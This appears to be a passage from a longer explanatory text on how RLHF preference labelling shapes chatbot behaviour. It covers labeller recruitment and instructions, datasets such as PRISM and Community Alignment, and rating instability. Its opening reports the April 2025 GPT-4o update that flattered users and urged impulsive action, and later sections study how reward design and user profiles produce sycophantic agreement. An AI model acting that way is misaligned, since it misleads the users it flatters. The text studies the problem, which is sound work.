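OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

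OpenAI said it trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the weight given to each one shapes the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering reply 0.3 higher. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.1, even though the main signal has not changed.

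Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy, and its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag the problem, as some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Some testers did say that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the user data were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

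In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would be better than relying on a single button press, because a user may later regret acting on flattering advice. But it is still measured one user at a time, and the two users in the expenses example might both remain satisfied for years with opposite advice.

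### Whether better instructions and labellers would be enough

Perhaps the fault lies in how developers collect preferences, and clearer instructions or better-trained labellers would correct it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with a user is often right, and that earlier work tended to count all agreement as a fault. They had a language model grade how far each reply in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On test items, the grader matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time.

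The table gives the share of comparisons in which the winning reply agreed with the user more than the losing one did, minus the share in which it agreed less. The last column covers only moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid.

| Dataset | Who chose | All comparisons | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
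| Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. The people who labelled Community Alignment slightly favoured replies that resisted a user's bad moral claim, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured replies that went along with it. A general human taste for flattery would have produced a strong preference for agreement in every dataset. Because the datasets also differ in their prompts and replies, the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the labellers and how much to their instructions. It does show that a strong preference for agreement in one dataset need not appear in another.

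Instructions to an automated judge can also reduce or increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation, the Claude 2 preference model selected less sycophantic replies. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with scoring instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than that of models whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions.

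However, better labelling cannot prevent all inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 already trained models. Stored information about a user gives a chatbot more clues about what that user would like to hear.

Good labelling weakens the argument from single conversations, which depends on scores rising when a reply matches the user's opinion. Careful labellers can remove much of that effect where it is clear that a claim is false or that the user has behaved badly. Suppose they learn to mark down empty agreement, so that agreeing scores 0.6 with each of the two users and the steady answer scores 0.9. The steady answer then totals 1.8 across the two conversations and agreeing totals 1.2, even though each conversation is scored separately.

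The expenses claim is harder because there is no answer to look up. A careful labeller may think that talking first and reporting openly are equally defensible and give each of them 0.8, whoever is asking. The policy then scores 1.6 in total whether it gives the two users opposite answers or the same one, so even a slight preference for agreeing with the user would teach it to tell each user what they already think.

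## Who the human labellers are and what they are told

When both replies in a comparison are defensible, the choice between them can depend on who the labellers are and what the developer tells them. In the two best-documented projects, both from 2022, OpenAI picked labellers who tended to agree with its researchers and gave them detailed guidance, while Anthropic picked people who wrote well and left more to their judgement.

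### OpenAI's screened contractors

OpenAI had already found it hard to pass a standard on to other people. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), its researchers sent the contracting firm Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. The firm's workers picked the best of four texts, so random guessing would have matched a researcher's choice 25 per cent of the time. The workers matched it 38 per cent of the time when judging sentiment and 46 per cent when judging summaries. The researchers matched one another only about 60 per cent of the time, so part of the difficulty was the task itself.

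For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and chose them with a four-part test. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political content, and researchers checked how often the flags matched their own. Candidates also ranked replies, which the researchers compared with their own rankings, and wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Lastly, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team with varied knowledge but could not, for legal reasons, hire people by demographic group. Its rough cutoffs were 75 per cent agreement with the researchers on flags and rankings, and a grade of 6 for the written answers.

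The researchers wrote the instructions, revised them during the project, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. At first they asked whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but labellers had to guess how somebody would use the text, so the researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the reply denigrated a protected group or contained violence. For close calls in the final evaluations, they told labellers to ask which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. In the expenses case, that test puts the labeller in the user's position and leaves out the friend and the employer.

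Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent of those who gave a nationality, and Americans 17 per cent. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. All 19 agreed that the instructions made their task clear, and most thought the pay was fair.

The screened labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, less than the 77.3 per cent among a second group that OpenAI hired from the same firms without the screening test. Selecting people partly for agreement with the researchers therefore did not make them agree more among themselves.

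These rates are also little evidence of how often labellers agree on moral questions. Only about 1 per cent of the prompts used to train the preference model were requests for a moral judgement, and about 8 per cent were requests for opinionated content. Most were requests to write, rewrite or explain something. Agreement on a divisive question can be far lower than the average. If six of ten labellers favour talking to the friend first and four favour reporting her, only 21 of the 45 possible pairs of labellers agree, or 47 per cent.

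Ouyang and colleagues said they were "aligning to our preferences" as researchers, and so indirectly to OpenAI's, because they wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases. They also named OpenAI's customers as an influence, since customers supplied most of the prompts. For much of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The researchers thought it impossible to train one system that matched everyone's preferences at once.

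### Anthropic's trusted crowdworkers

Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret the two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, "as they see fit", because they wanted to test a training method rather than define the terms. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as useful, for the effort involved, as a smaller dataset that was checked more thoroughly.

The researchers began with American workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept those who wrote in a varied and sophisticated way, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. They added freelancers from Upwork, vetted in a similar way, to form a group of about 30 "select" workers. They banned a few people for very poor work but removed nobody for disagreeing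 about which reply was better.

The project collected about 160,000 comparisons from a small group of workers. If 20 people made 80 per cent of them, each made about 6,400 on average. One prolific worker who consistently put loyalty above honesty could have influenced the preference model more than hundreds of occasional workers.

The workers also had more guidance than "as they see fit" suggests. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful and that the assistant should be polite, appropriately humble and unwilling to condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour. It also gave them sample replies with verdicts, such as "a terrible response" for one that invented the price of a flight. The researchers discussed difficult cases with the select workers on Slack. The workers' own judgement mattered most in cases this guidance didn't settle. For example, the instructions said the assistant should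 help as a friend or an expert would, but a friend and an auditor might well give opposite advice about an inflated expenses claim.

In Anthropic's survey, 68 per cent of the 28 select workers who replied were white, as were 82 per cent of the 115 who replied from the general pool. None of the select workers was over 54. Anthropic had tried workers from other countries but found their work noticeably worse in spot checks. It did not study the difference systematically, so it had little evidence for its decision to rely on Americans.

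Anthropic tried to pay all its labellers well above California's minimum wage. It paid Upwork freelancers by the hour but Mechanical Turk workers by the task, which encouraged them to finish conversations quickly.

When Anthropic's researchers compared the workers' choices with their own, the two matched only about 63 per cent of the time. OpenAI's figure of 73 per cent measures agreement among labellers, and on different conversations, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic had invited workers to use their own standards, so some disagreement with the researchers was to be expected. At OpenAI, a low match with the researchers would have counted as failure, because labellers were supposed to apply the researchers' standard.

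Anthropic also asked workers to review one another's choices. It found that the choices became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so people who often raised difficult topics tended to receive lower agreement scores. A developer who dismissed labellers with low scores could lose the people most willing to ask about contested topics.

### DeepMind's separate rules

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to reduce the ambiguity by dividing the criterion into parts. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described a chatbot called Sparrow that had to follow 23 short rules. One rule prohibited threatening statements, and another prohibited financial advice but allowed general answers about investment. The researchers noted that broad words such as "toxicity" can be ambiguous, so they drew on published classifications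 of abusive language. They also consulted a lawyer about the rules on legal, medical and financial advice.

Labellers for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow did two jobs. In one, they picked the best of several replies without judging them rule by rule. In the other, they were given a single rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then judged whether it had. DeepMind trained a preference model on the first set of judgements and a model that predicts rule violations on the second, then used both to train Sparrow. When labellers tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations.

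A rule gives labellers a narrower question, but somebody must still decide which rules to write. Labellers also sometimes disagreed about whether a response broke a rule, and Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that some rules were ambiguous or not specific enough. Their rule against "harmful" generalisations about groups, for instance, still contains a value judgement.

The rules also leave many disputes open. For example, a reply that advises talking to the friend first and one that advises reporting her openly can both comply with the rule "Do not help the user conceal wrongdoing". A labeller still has to choose between them on an overall impression. Rules are more useful for setting limits on acceptable replies than for ranking replies within those limits.

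### Three roles a labeller can have

OpenAI and Anthropic expected different things from their labellers. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers and argues that a developer should first decide which one its labellers have, because the choice affects the whole procedure. The table summarises his advice and separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks.

| Labellers' role | Whom to choose | Example of a question | How to check the answers | What to do with disagreement |
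|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers | Treat it mainly as error |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this reply true? | See whether labellers agree | Usually take the majority answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Do not expect agreement | Keep the proportions |
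| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this reply? | Do not expect agreement | Settle it by a fair rule, such as majority vote |

The six-to-four vote on the expenses claim therefore means something different in each role. If the labellers are extending the designers' judgement, the designers may look at the case themselves and side with the four. If the labellers are evidence of what the community thinks, the useful result is that 60 per cent favoured talking first. If they have authority, talking first wins under majority rule, and the designers have reason to accept it even if they think it mistaken.

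According to Coyne, a single crowdworker has no authority over how a chatbot behaves. A group can gain some if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to follow its decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic recruited a group like this in 2022.

Coyne thinks a developer cannot consistently give labellers independent authority and also remove those who disagree with the designers, because removing them destroys the independence that the authority depends on. Combining the designers' judgement with evidence about facts is usually a mistake too, since the two set different standards, unless the designers simply aim to follow the facts or the community's views. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, we may have reason to respect a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right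 and because jurors are chosen at random.

Coyne finds smaller conflicts of this kind in both founding projects. OpenAI wanted labellers to apply its standard, but it also selected people who said they could recognise what offended various groups, which treats them as having knowledge of their own. Anthropic wanted its workers' independent judgement but discussed hard cases with them, which introduced its own judgement. The charge against OpenAI seems too strong. If its researchers wanted to avoid offending people whose cultures they didn't know, they needed labellers who knew more than they did, and that falls under Coyne's exception.

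Coyne's criticism of vague instructions is more persuasive. OpenAI asked labellers to ensure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not say whose idea of harm to use. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of standards "fragmentation" and suggests that it may partly explain why labellers so often disagree. The labellers may not notice the problem, which would explain why all 19 survey respondents found OpenAI's instructions clear.

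Confusion about roles can also hide who is responsible for a chatbot's behaviour. A company that says it deferred to experts or the public appears to share responsibility with them, even if it kept control by having its own staff write the rules and overrule the labellers.

Coyne recommends a different procedure for each quality: designers decide on tone, knowledgeable labellers judge medicine doses, labellers report what their communities find offensive, and a representative group decides political controversies. This costs more and leaves open how to weigh the qualities against each other. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard can settle the question, he thinks the answer can rest on the designers' judgement or on public authority, but not on evidence. If the expenses claim is such a question, a developer must either take responsibility for the answer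 or give a representative group the power to decide it. Someone who believes the claim has a correct moral answer can reject this conclusion and look for labellers who are good at finding that answer. Coyne accepts that choosing the labellers' role in effect means taking a position on the nature of moral standards.

### The labelling business in 2025 and 2026

Since 2022, labelling has become a large business run mostly by contracting firms. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion in June 2025, which led some of Meta's competitors to take their work elsewhere. Reuters reported the following month that a lesser-known rival, Surge AI, had earned more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with about $870 million for Scale.

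Pay varies with the worker's qualifications. The *Guardian* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, paid people to rate the Gemini chatbot's answers, starting at $16 an hour, or $21 for more experienced "super raters". Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals to train AI systems, said the next month that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to help teach its AI to build financial models.

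Developers have moved towards such specialists because chatbots now answer questions that an ordinary labeller cannot judge. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 of its labellers, whom it calls AI tutors. According to Business Insider, xAI told staff it would put fewer resources into generalists and expand its team of specialists. By contrast, TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic had stopped letting raters skip prompts outside their expertise. It told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

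In Coyne's terms, specialists are better evidence about facts. An accountant can tell whether a chatbot has correctly described the tax treatment of an expenses claim. But her training doesn't make her a better judge of whether loyalty to a friend should come before honesty to an employer, and her profession may incline her to one side. Switching to credentialed experts can therefore make a preference model more accurate on technical subjects while narrowing the range of people who judge contested value questions.

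Users also do some of this labelling without pay. OpenAI, for example, used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. Users know what they wanted from a reply, while a hired labeller has to guess. But users decide for themselves whether to rate, no one gives them a shared criterion, and frequent users who rate replies readily have more influence than everyone else.

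Companies now publish less about their labellers and the instructions they give them than OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022. In its May 2025 report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic says that it hires workers through data platforms to choose between replies, and that it expects those platforms to pay fairly and protect workers' well-being. The report does not include survey results or task instructions like those Bai and colleagues printed. OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a long statement of how its models should behave, and said in 2024 that it intended to use it as guidance for labellers. Outsiders cannot read OpenAI's instructions for particular tasks.

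### What leaked guidelines told labellers

In February 2025, Business Insider described internal documents that xAI used to train tutors working on its chatbot, Grok. The company told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It said that being "woke" had begun as awareness of social issues but had become "a breeding ground for bias". It also listed subjects, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them. Some of the workers who spoke to Business Insider thought the training favoured right-wing views.

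The instructions would probably change how tutors compared replies. Suppose a user asks why prison sentences differ between groups, and only one of two replies mentions racial discrimination. A tutor who had learned to watch for "woke" bias might mark that reply down even if she thought it more accurate. xAI could answer that language models learn a left-wing slant from their training text, and that its tutors were correcting it. Either way, the instructions asked tutors to apply the company's view of where bias lies. xAI advertises Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", which suggests that its labellers provide evidence. If they were mainly applying the company's view, this would be the kind of misleading description that worries Coyne.

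Surge AI's guidelines dealt with narrower questions. In July 2025 *Inc.* magazine reported on a safety document that the firm had left publicly accessible online. It covered subjects such as medical advice, sexual content, hate speech and violence, and gave labellers examples of requests that a chatbot should accept or refuse. Some of the distinctions were fine. For instance, the guidelines treated writing that attacked gay people as unacceptable but allowed a mild joke about them. Many people, including some gay people, would draw that line elsewhere, but labellers who follow the document don't have to decide where to draw it.

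These leaks show how much a developer or contractor can decide before labellers compare any responses. They don't show how much the instructions changed the finished chatbots, since labellers may ignore guidance and companies use other training methods too. Two sets of guidelines are also too few to show what is typical of the industry.

### Whether different people prefer different models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the largest public attempt to find out how much it matters who gives the feedback. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. The sample included about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, chosen to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers recruited the others through 33 separate national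 studies, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. All the participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models. The researchers asked for two on any subject, two on something that reflected the participant's values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers did not define a good answer for participants. They told the 21 models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. The study collected 8,011 conversations in which every rating could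 be traced to a detailed but pseudonymous profile. Few other datasets offer this, which is why *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of fitting models to individual users, also used PRISM.

Survey participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each quality between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings that averaged 54 and were spread across the scale. The qualities people said they wanted were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer. A developer who relies on surveys may therefore build a different chatbot from one who relies on comparisons between answers, even with the same participants.

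Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models changed with participants' region and the kind of conversation they were having. In simulations where a sample of participants chose one model for everyone, the make-up of the sample affected how satisfied the wider population would be. A company that tested its chatbots only on Americans could therefore release one that people elsewhere would not have chosen.

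Only some of these differences come from taste. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers found some links between people's backgrounds and the subjects they raised, although people from a mix of backgrounds raised every subject. A model may rank lower in one region because people there asked about topics it handles badly. Some regional groups were small, and a person's ratings can vary from one occasion to the next, so small changes in rank may mean little.

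Even if groups differ on average, a person's group may be a poor guide to her choices. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) with models that predicted how individual labellers would judge whether comments were toxic. Adding the labellers' gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and other colleagues trained larger language models on five labelling tasks. Demographic details appeared to help, but mainly because a particular combination of them could identify an individual labeller, whose habits the model had learned. The models learned little about how women or older people in general choose. Whiting and Watts's finding about demographics and common sense is consistent with this.

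Labellers' attitudes may matter more than their identities. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked American labellers about both. Labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, and more likely to rate harmless text in African American English as toxic. Balancing labellers by age and gender alone would not control for that difference.

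Demographic balance can still be useful, but its value depends on the labellers' role. If a developer wants evidence of the range of opinion on loyalty and honesty, it could ask potential labellers about those values directly and recruit people who disagree. If it wants labellers to have authority, a group that leaves out most of the public has a weak claim to it, even if its members would vote the same way as everyone else.

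## What a single comparison measures

Even a developer that chooses its labellers well has to ask whether their choices express values. A labeller who prefers talking first in the £40 expenses case does not necessarily put loyalty above reporting, because the task required her to pick a reply whether or not she had a view. She may also have responded to the reply's tone, or to a guess about what the chatbot could do.

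Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that RLHF assumes people have preferences between the replies and that the labelling task brings those preferences out. They argue that researchers have largely neglected both assumptions, and they draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology to distinguish four things a recorded answer may be.

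### Four kinds of answer

A genuine preference reflects a taste or value that the labeller holds. She will probably give much the same answer next month, rewording the question will not reverse it, and it will be consistent with her related opinions and how she acts.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but wants to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea in 1964. He found that on many policy questions, many people's answers were almost uncorrelated with the answers they gave to the same questions months later.

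People form a constructed preference on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" rather than "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. In the expenses case, the word "friend" may make a labeller think of loyalty, while "false claim" may make her think of honesty. She might care about both and answer differently on another day.

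A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the procedure. The labeller may have misread a reply, for instance, or misunderstood the rating scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, wording questions more carefully when people construct their preferences, and fixing the task when it produces artefacts. A developer cannot choose among these remedies from one answer, because all four kinds of answer look the same in the data. If ten people each chose by tossing a coin, they would split six to four, or more unevenly, about three times in four. The vote on the expenses claim is therefore weak evidence that most labellers would put loyalty first. Random choices tend to cancel out in a larger group, but the effects of wording may not, since the same phrase can push many people in the same direction.

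### One word, several questions

Labellers with firm preferences can also interpret the same question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third useful for taking action. They might agree about how much each quality matters and still choose different replies. Anyone who looked only at their choices would think they had different values.

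Asking labellers the same question again does not reveal this problem, because each labeller can apply her own reading consistently. To detect it, a developer would have to interview labellers about how they understood the criterion, or test statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups.

The same can happen with "integrity", and with "common sense" when one labeller reads it as practical judgement and another as moral intuition. Each might give the other's answer if they used the other's interpretation.

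Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the right response to disagreement between labellers depends on its cause. If labellers have different values, a developer can model their preferences separately, but if they interpret the question differently, the developer should clarify it. This is good advice for "helpful", since a developer can ask separately which reply is more informative and which is more supportive. It is harder to follow for a contested concept, because a clearer definition would favour one side. Definitions also contain abstract words that labellers can interpret differently.

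### When people rated the same thing twice

To look for unstable answers, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, the international collection of slider ratings, for people who had rated very similar material more than once. In 136 cases, about 20 per cent of the similar pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In 44 of these cases, the prompt, reply and model were identical, yet the ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35.

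The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57 per cent) as non-attitudes and 14 (32 per cent) as constructed preferences. One person, for example, scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. Four cases were artefacts, including a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. The researchers thought one case reflected a real but unsettled view.

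| Subject of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics or politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 57 per cent covers only cases that the researchers selected because the ratings diverged, so it does not mean that most PRISM ratings are empty. All the non-attitudes concerned small talk or facts, and only four of the 44 cases involved ethics or politics. The researchers also considered the subject of an exchange when classifying it, which partly explains the pattern in the table. PRISM participants could also see several answers at once, so a person might reasonably have rated a greeting lower because a better one appeared beside it.

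A second test used ratings of requests rather than replies. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs among these prompts that they considered equivalent despite different wording. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases (16.7 per cent), and by no more than 15 points in about 71 per cent of cases.

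Ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 5 per cent of cases for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24 per cent for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. However, a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor requests are not quite the same. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly and the other how to maximise power output, which may sound less like sabotage, so people who rated the second request lower may have noticed a real difference.

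Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They do not say what total this percentage is based on. In an appendix, they describe simulated panels of five raters and count 17 reversals with the more consistent half of the raters and 11 with the less consistent half. Seventeen reversals in 150 prompts would be about 11 per cent, and the two counts together would be almost 19 per cent, so the published figure may combine them.

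For this analysis, the researchers called people inconsistent if their ratings varied widely within one category of harm, compared with their ratings of random prompts. Since a category can contain both mild and severe requests, someone who judges each request on its details may look inconsistent. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. A developer who removed the less consistent half would therefore get stricter labels, and might be excluding people for being permissive rather than careless.

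These tests give good reason to suspect that some preference data is unstable, but they don't show how much this affects a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a trained preference model. A slider rating can also move by 30 points without changing which of two replies a person prefers. Developers could measure the problem more directly by showing labellers some comparisons twice. The researchers estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 project would cost $250. They also suggest letting labellers say they are unsure.

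### Length and confident tone

Even a labeller with a settled view of the advice may be swayed by its presentation. *PARIKSHA*, a 2024 study of how people and language models judge multilingual replies, found that both slightly favoured the longer of two replies, people a little more than models. This preference grew with the difference in length, but weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. Favouring the longer reply is not always a mistake, since it may cover something important that the shorter one leaves out.

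A preference for confident wording is more worrying. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of replies and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also affected how people judged errors in the replies. Their overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that RLHF may make a chatbot disproportionately assertive.

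In the expenses case, a labeller who leans towards reporting the claim might still choose "Talk to her first, because that is what friends do" over a hesitant recommendation to report it. A developer could separate the advice from its tone by having each recommendation written both confidently and hesitantly. If the labeller's preference changed with the tone, the original choice would reveal little about their views on loyalty or honesty.

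Surface features can also work in combination. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.74. They then gave the models four features of each reply: its length, whether it refused the request, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. The best score rose to 0.84. Each feature had a weak effect alone, but their interactions influenced the predictions. A developer who checked only whether longer replies usually win could miss, say, a tendency to reward long answers and short refusals. The improvement doesn't prove that labellers chose for superficial reasons, because a refusal or a toxic remark may be what they were supposed to judge.

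Researchers can also search for such features without deciding in advance what to look for. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into separate features that people can recognise. Across six preference datasets, 5 to 10 simple concepts, such as a reply having several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the signal that predicted people's choices.

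### What labellers think the system can do

Two labellers with the same values may also disagree because they have different beliefs about the system being trained. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeller who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, while one who expects it to make mistakes will prefer the long one, even though she is just as keen to arrive quickly.

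In a simpler version, a safe move earns nothing, while a risky move leads to a gain or an equal loss, depending on what the system does next. The risky move is better only if the system will choose correctly more than half the time. A labeller who overestimates the system's accuracy may therefore teach it to take risks it cannot handle. In simulations of an agent crossing a grid with cliffs, training generally worked best, though not in every condition, when the simulated labeller's estimate of the agent's error rate was close to the true rate.

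Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect people's choices, using videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched no introductory video. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pair showing a faster and a more cautious way to legally drive the same route.

People who had seen the crash leaned further towards the cautious clips than people who had seen good driving. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.015) but small, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the groups. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 in each group, after applying attention checks and randomly removing people to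 make the groups equal. They also counted only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

Nobody in the study judged a chatbot, so applying its findings to conversations with one is an inference. In the expenses case, a labeller might favour talking first because she doubts that a chatbot can tell fraud from an honest mistake. She might accept advice to report the friend if she trusted the chatbot to ask the right questions beforehand. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a system's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds.

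### The reply that nobody offered

Even a labeller with clear values and accurate beliefs may not be offered the reply she wants, such as advice to give the friend a week to correct the claim. If she picks talking first as the closest option, her recorded choice will look the same as if she thought it the best possible advice. Three possible replies can be ranked in six ways, and choosing talking first over reporting is compatible with three of them.

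*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labellers express. For instance, if every reply in a dataset had the same length, labellers could not express a preference for shorter replies.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest investigation of this problem. It gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model hardly ever writes the religious reply, labellers will rarely be able to choose it, however many of them would prefer it.

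The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. The replies varied along two dimensions used in international research on values: religion and tradition versus secular reasoning, and economic and physical security versus individual autonomy. People's choices varied widely in every country.

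When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their replies leaned almost entirely towards secular reasoning and individual autonomy. By the study's measure, the replies covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. On average, a set of four replies from one model included a traditional reply 15 per cent of the time and a security-minded one 30 per cent of the time. Sampling words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values, because differently worded replies can express the same values.

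Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely to appear in the same set. They did this by asking one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". Traditional replies then appeared in 60 per cent of sets and security-minded ones in 53 per cent.

The researchers tested the remedy on prompts from PRISM, with GPT-4o standing in for labellers who always favoured one set of values. Fine-tuning on choices among ordinary replies did little better than chance at moving models towards those values. With the more varied replies, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Varied replies from a single model also worked better than ordinary replies from 21 models. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows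 that varied replies make a consistent preference easier to learn, but not that real labellers are that consistent.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so other researchers can see where they disagree.

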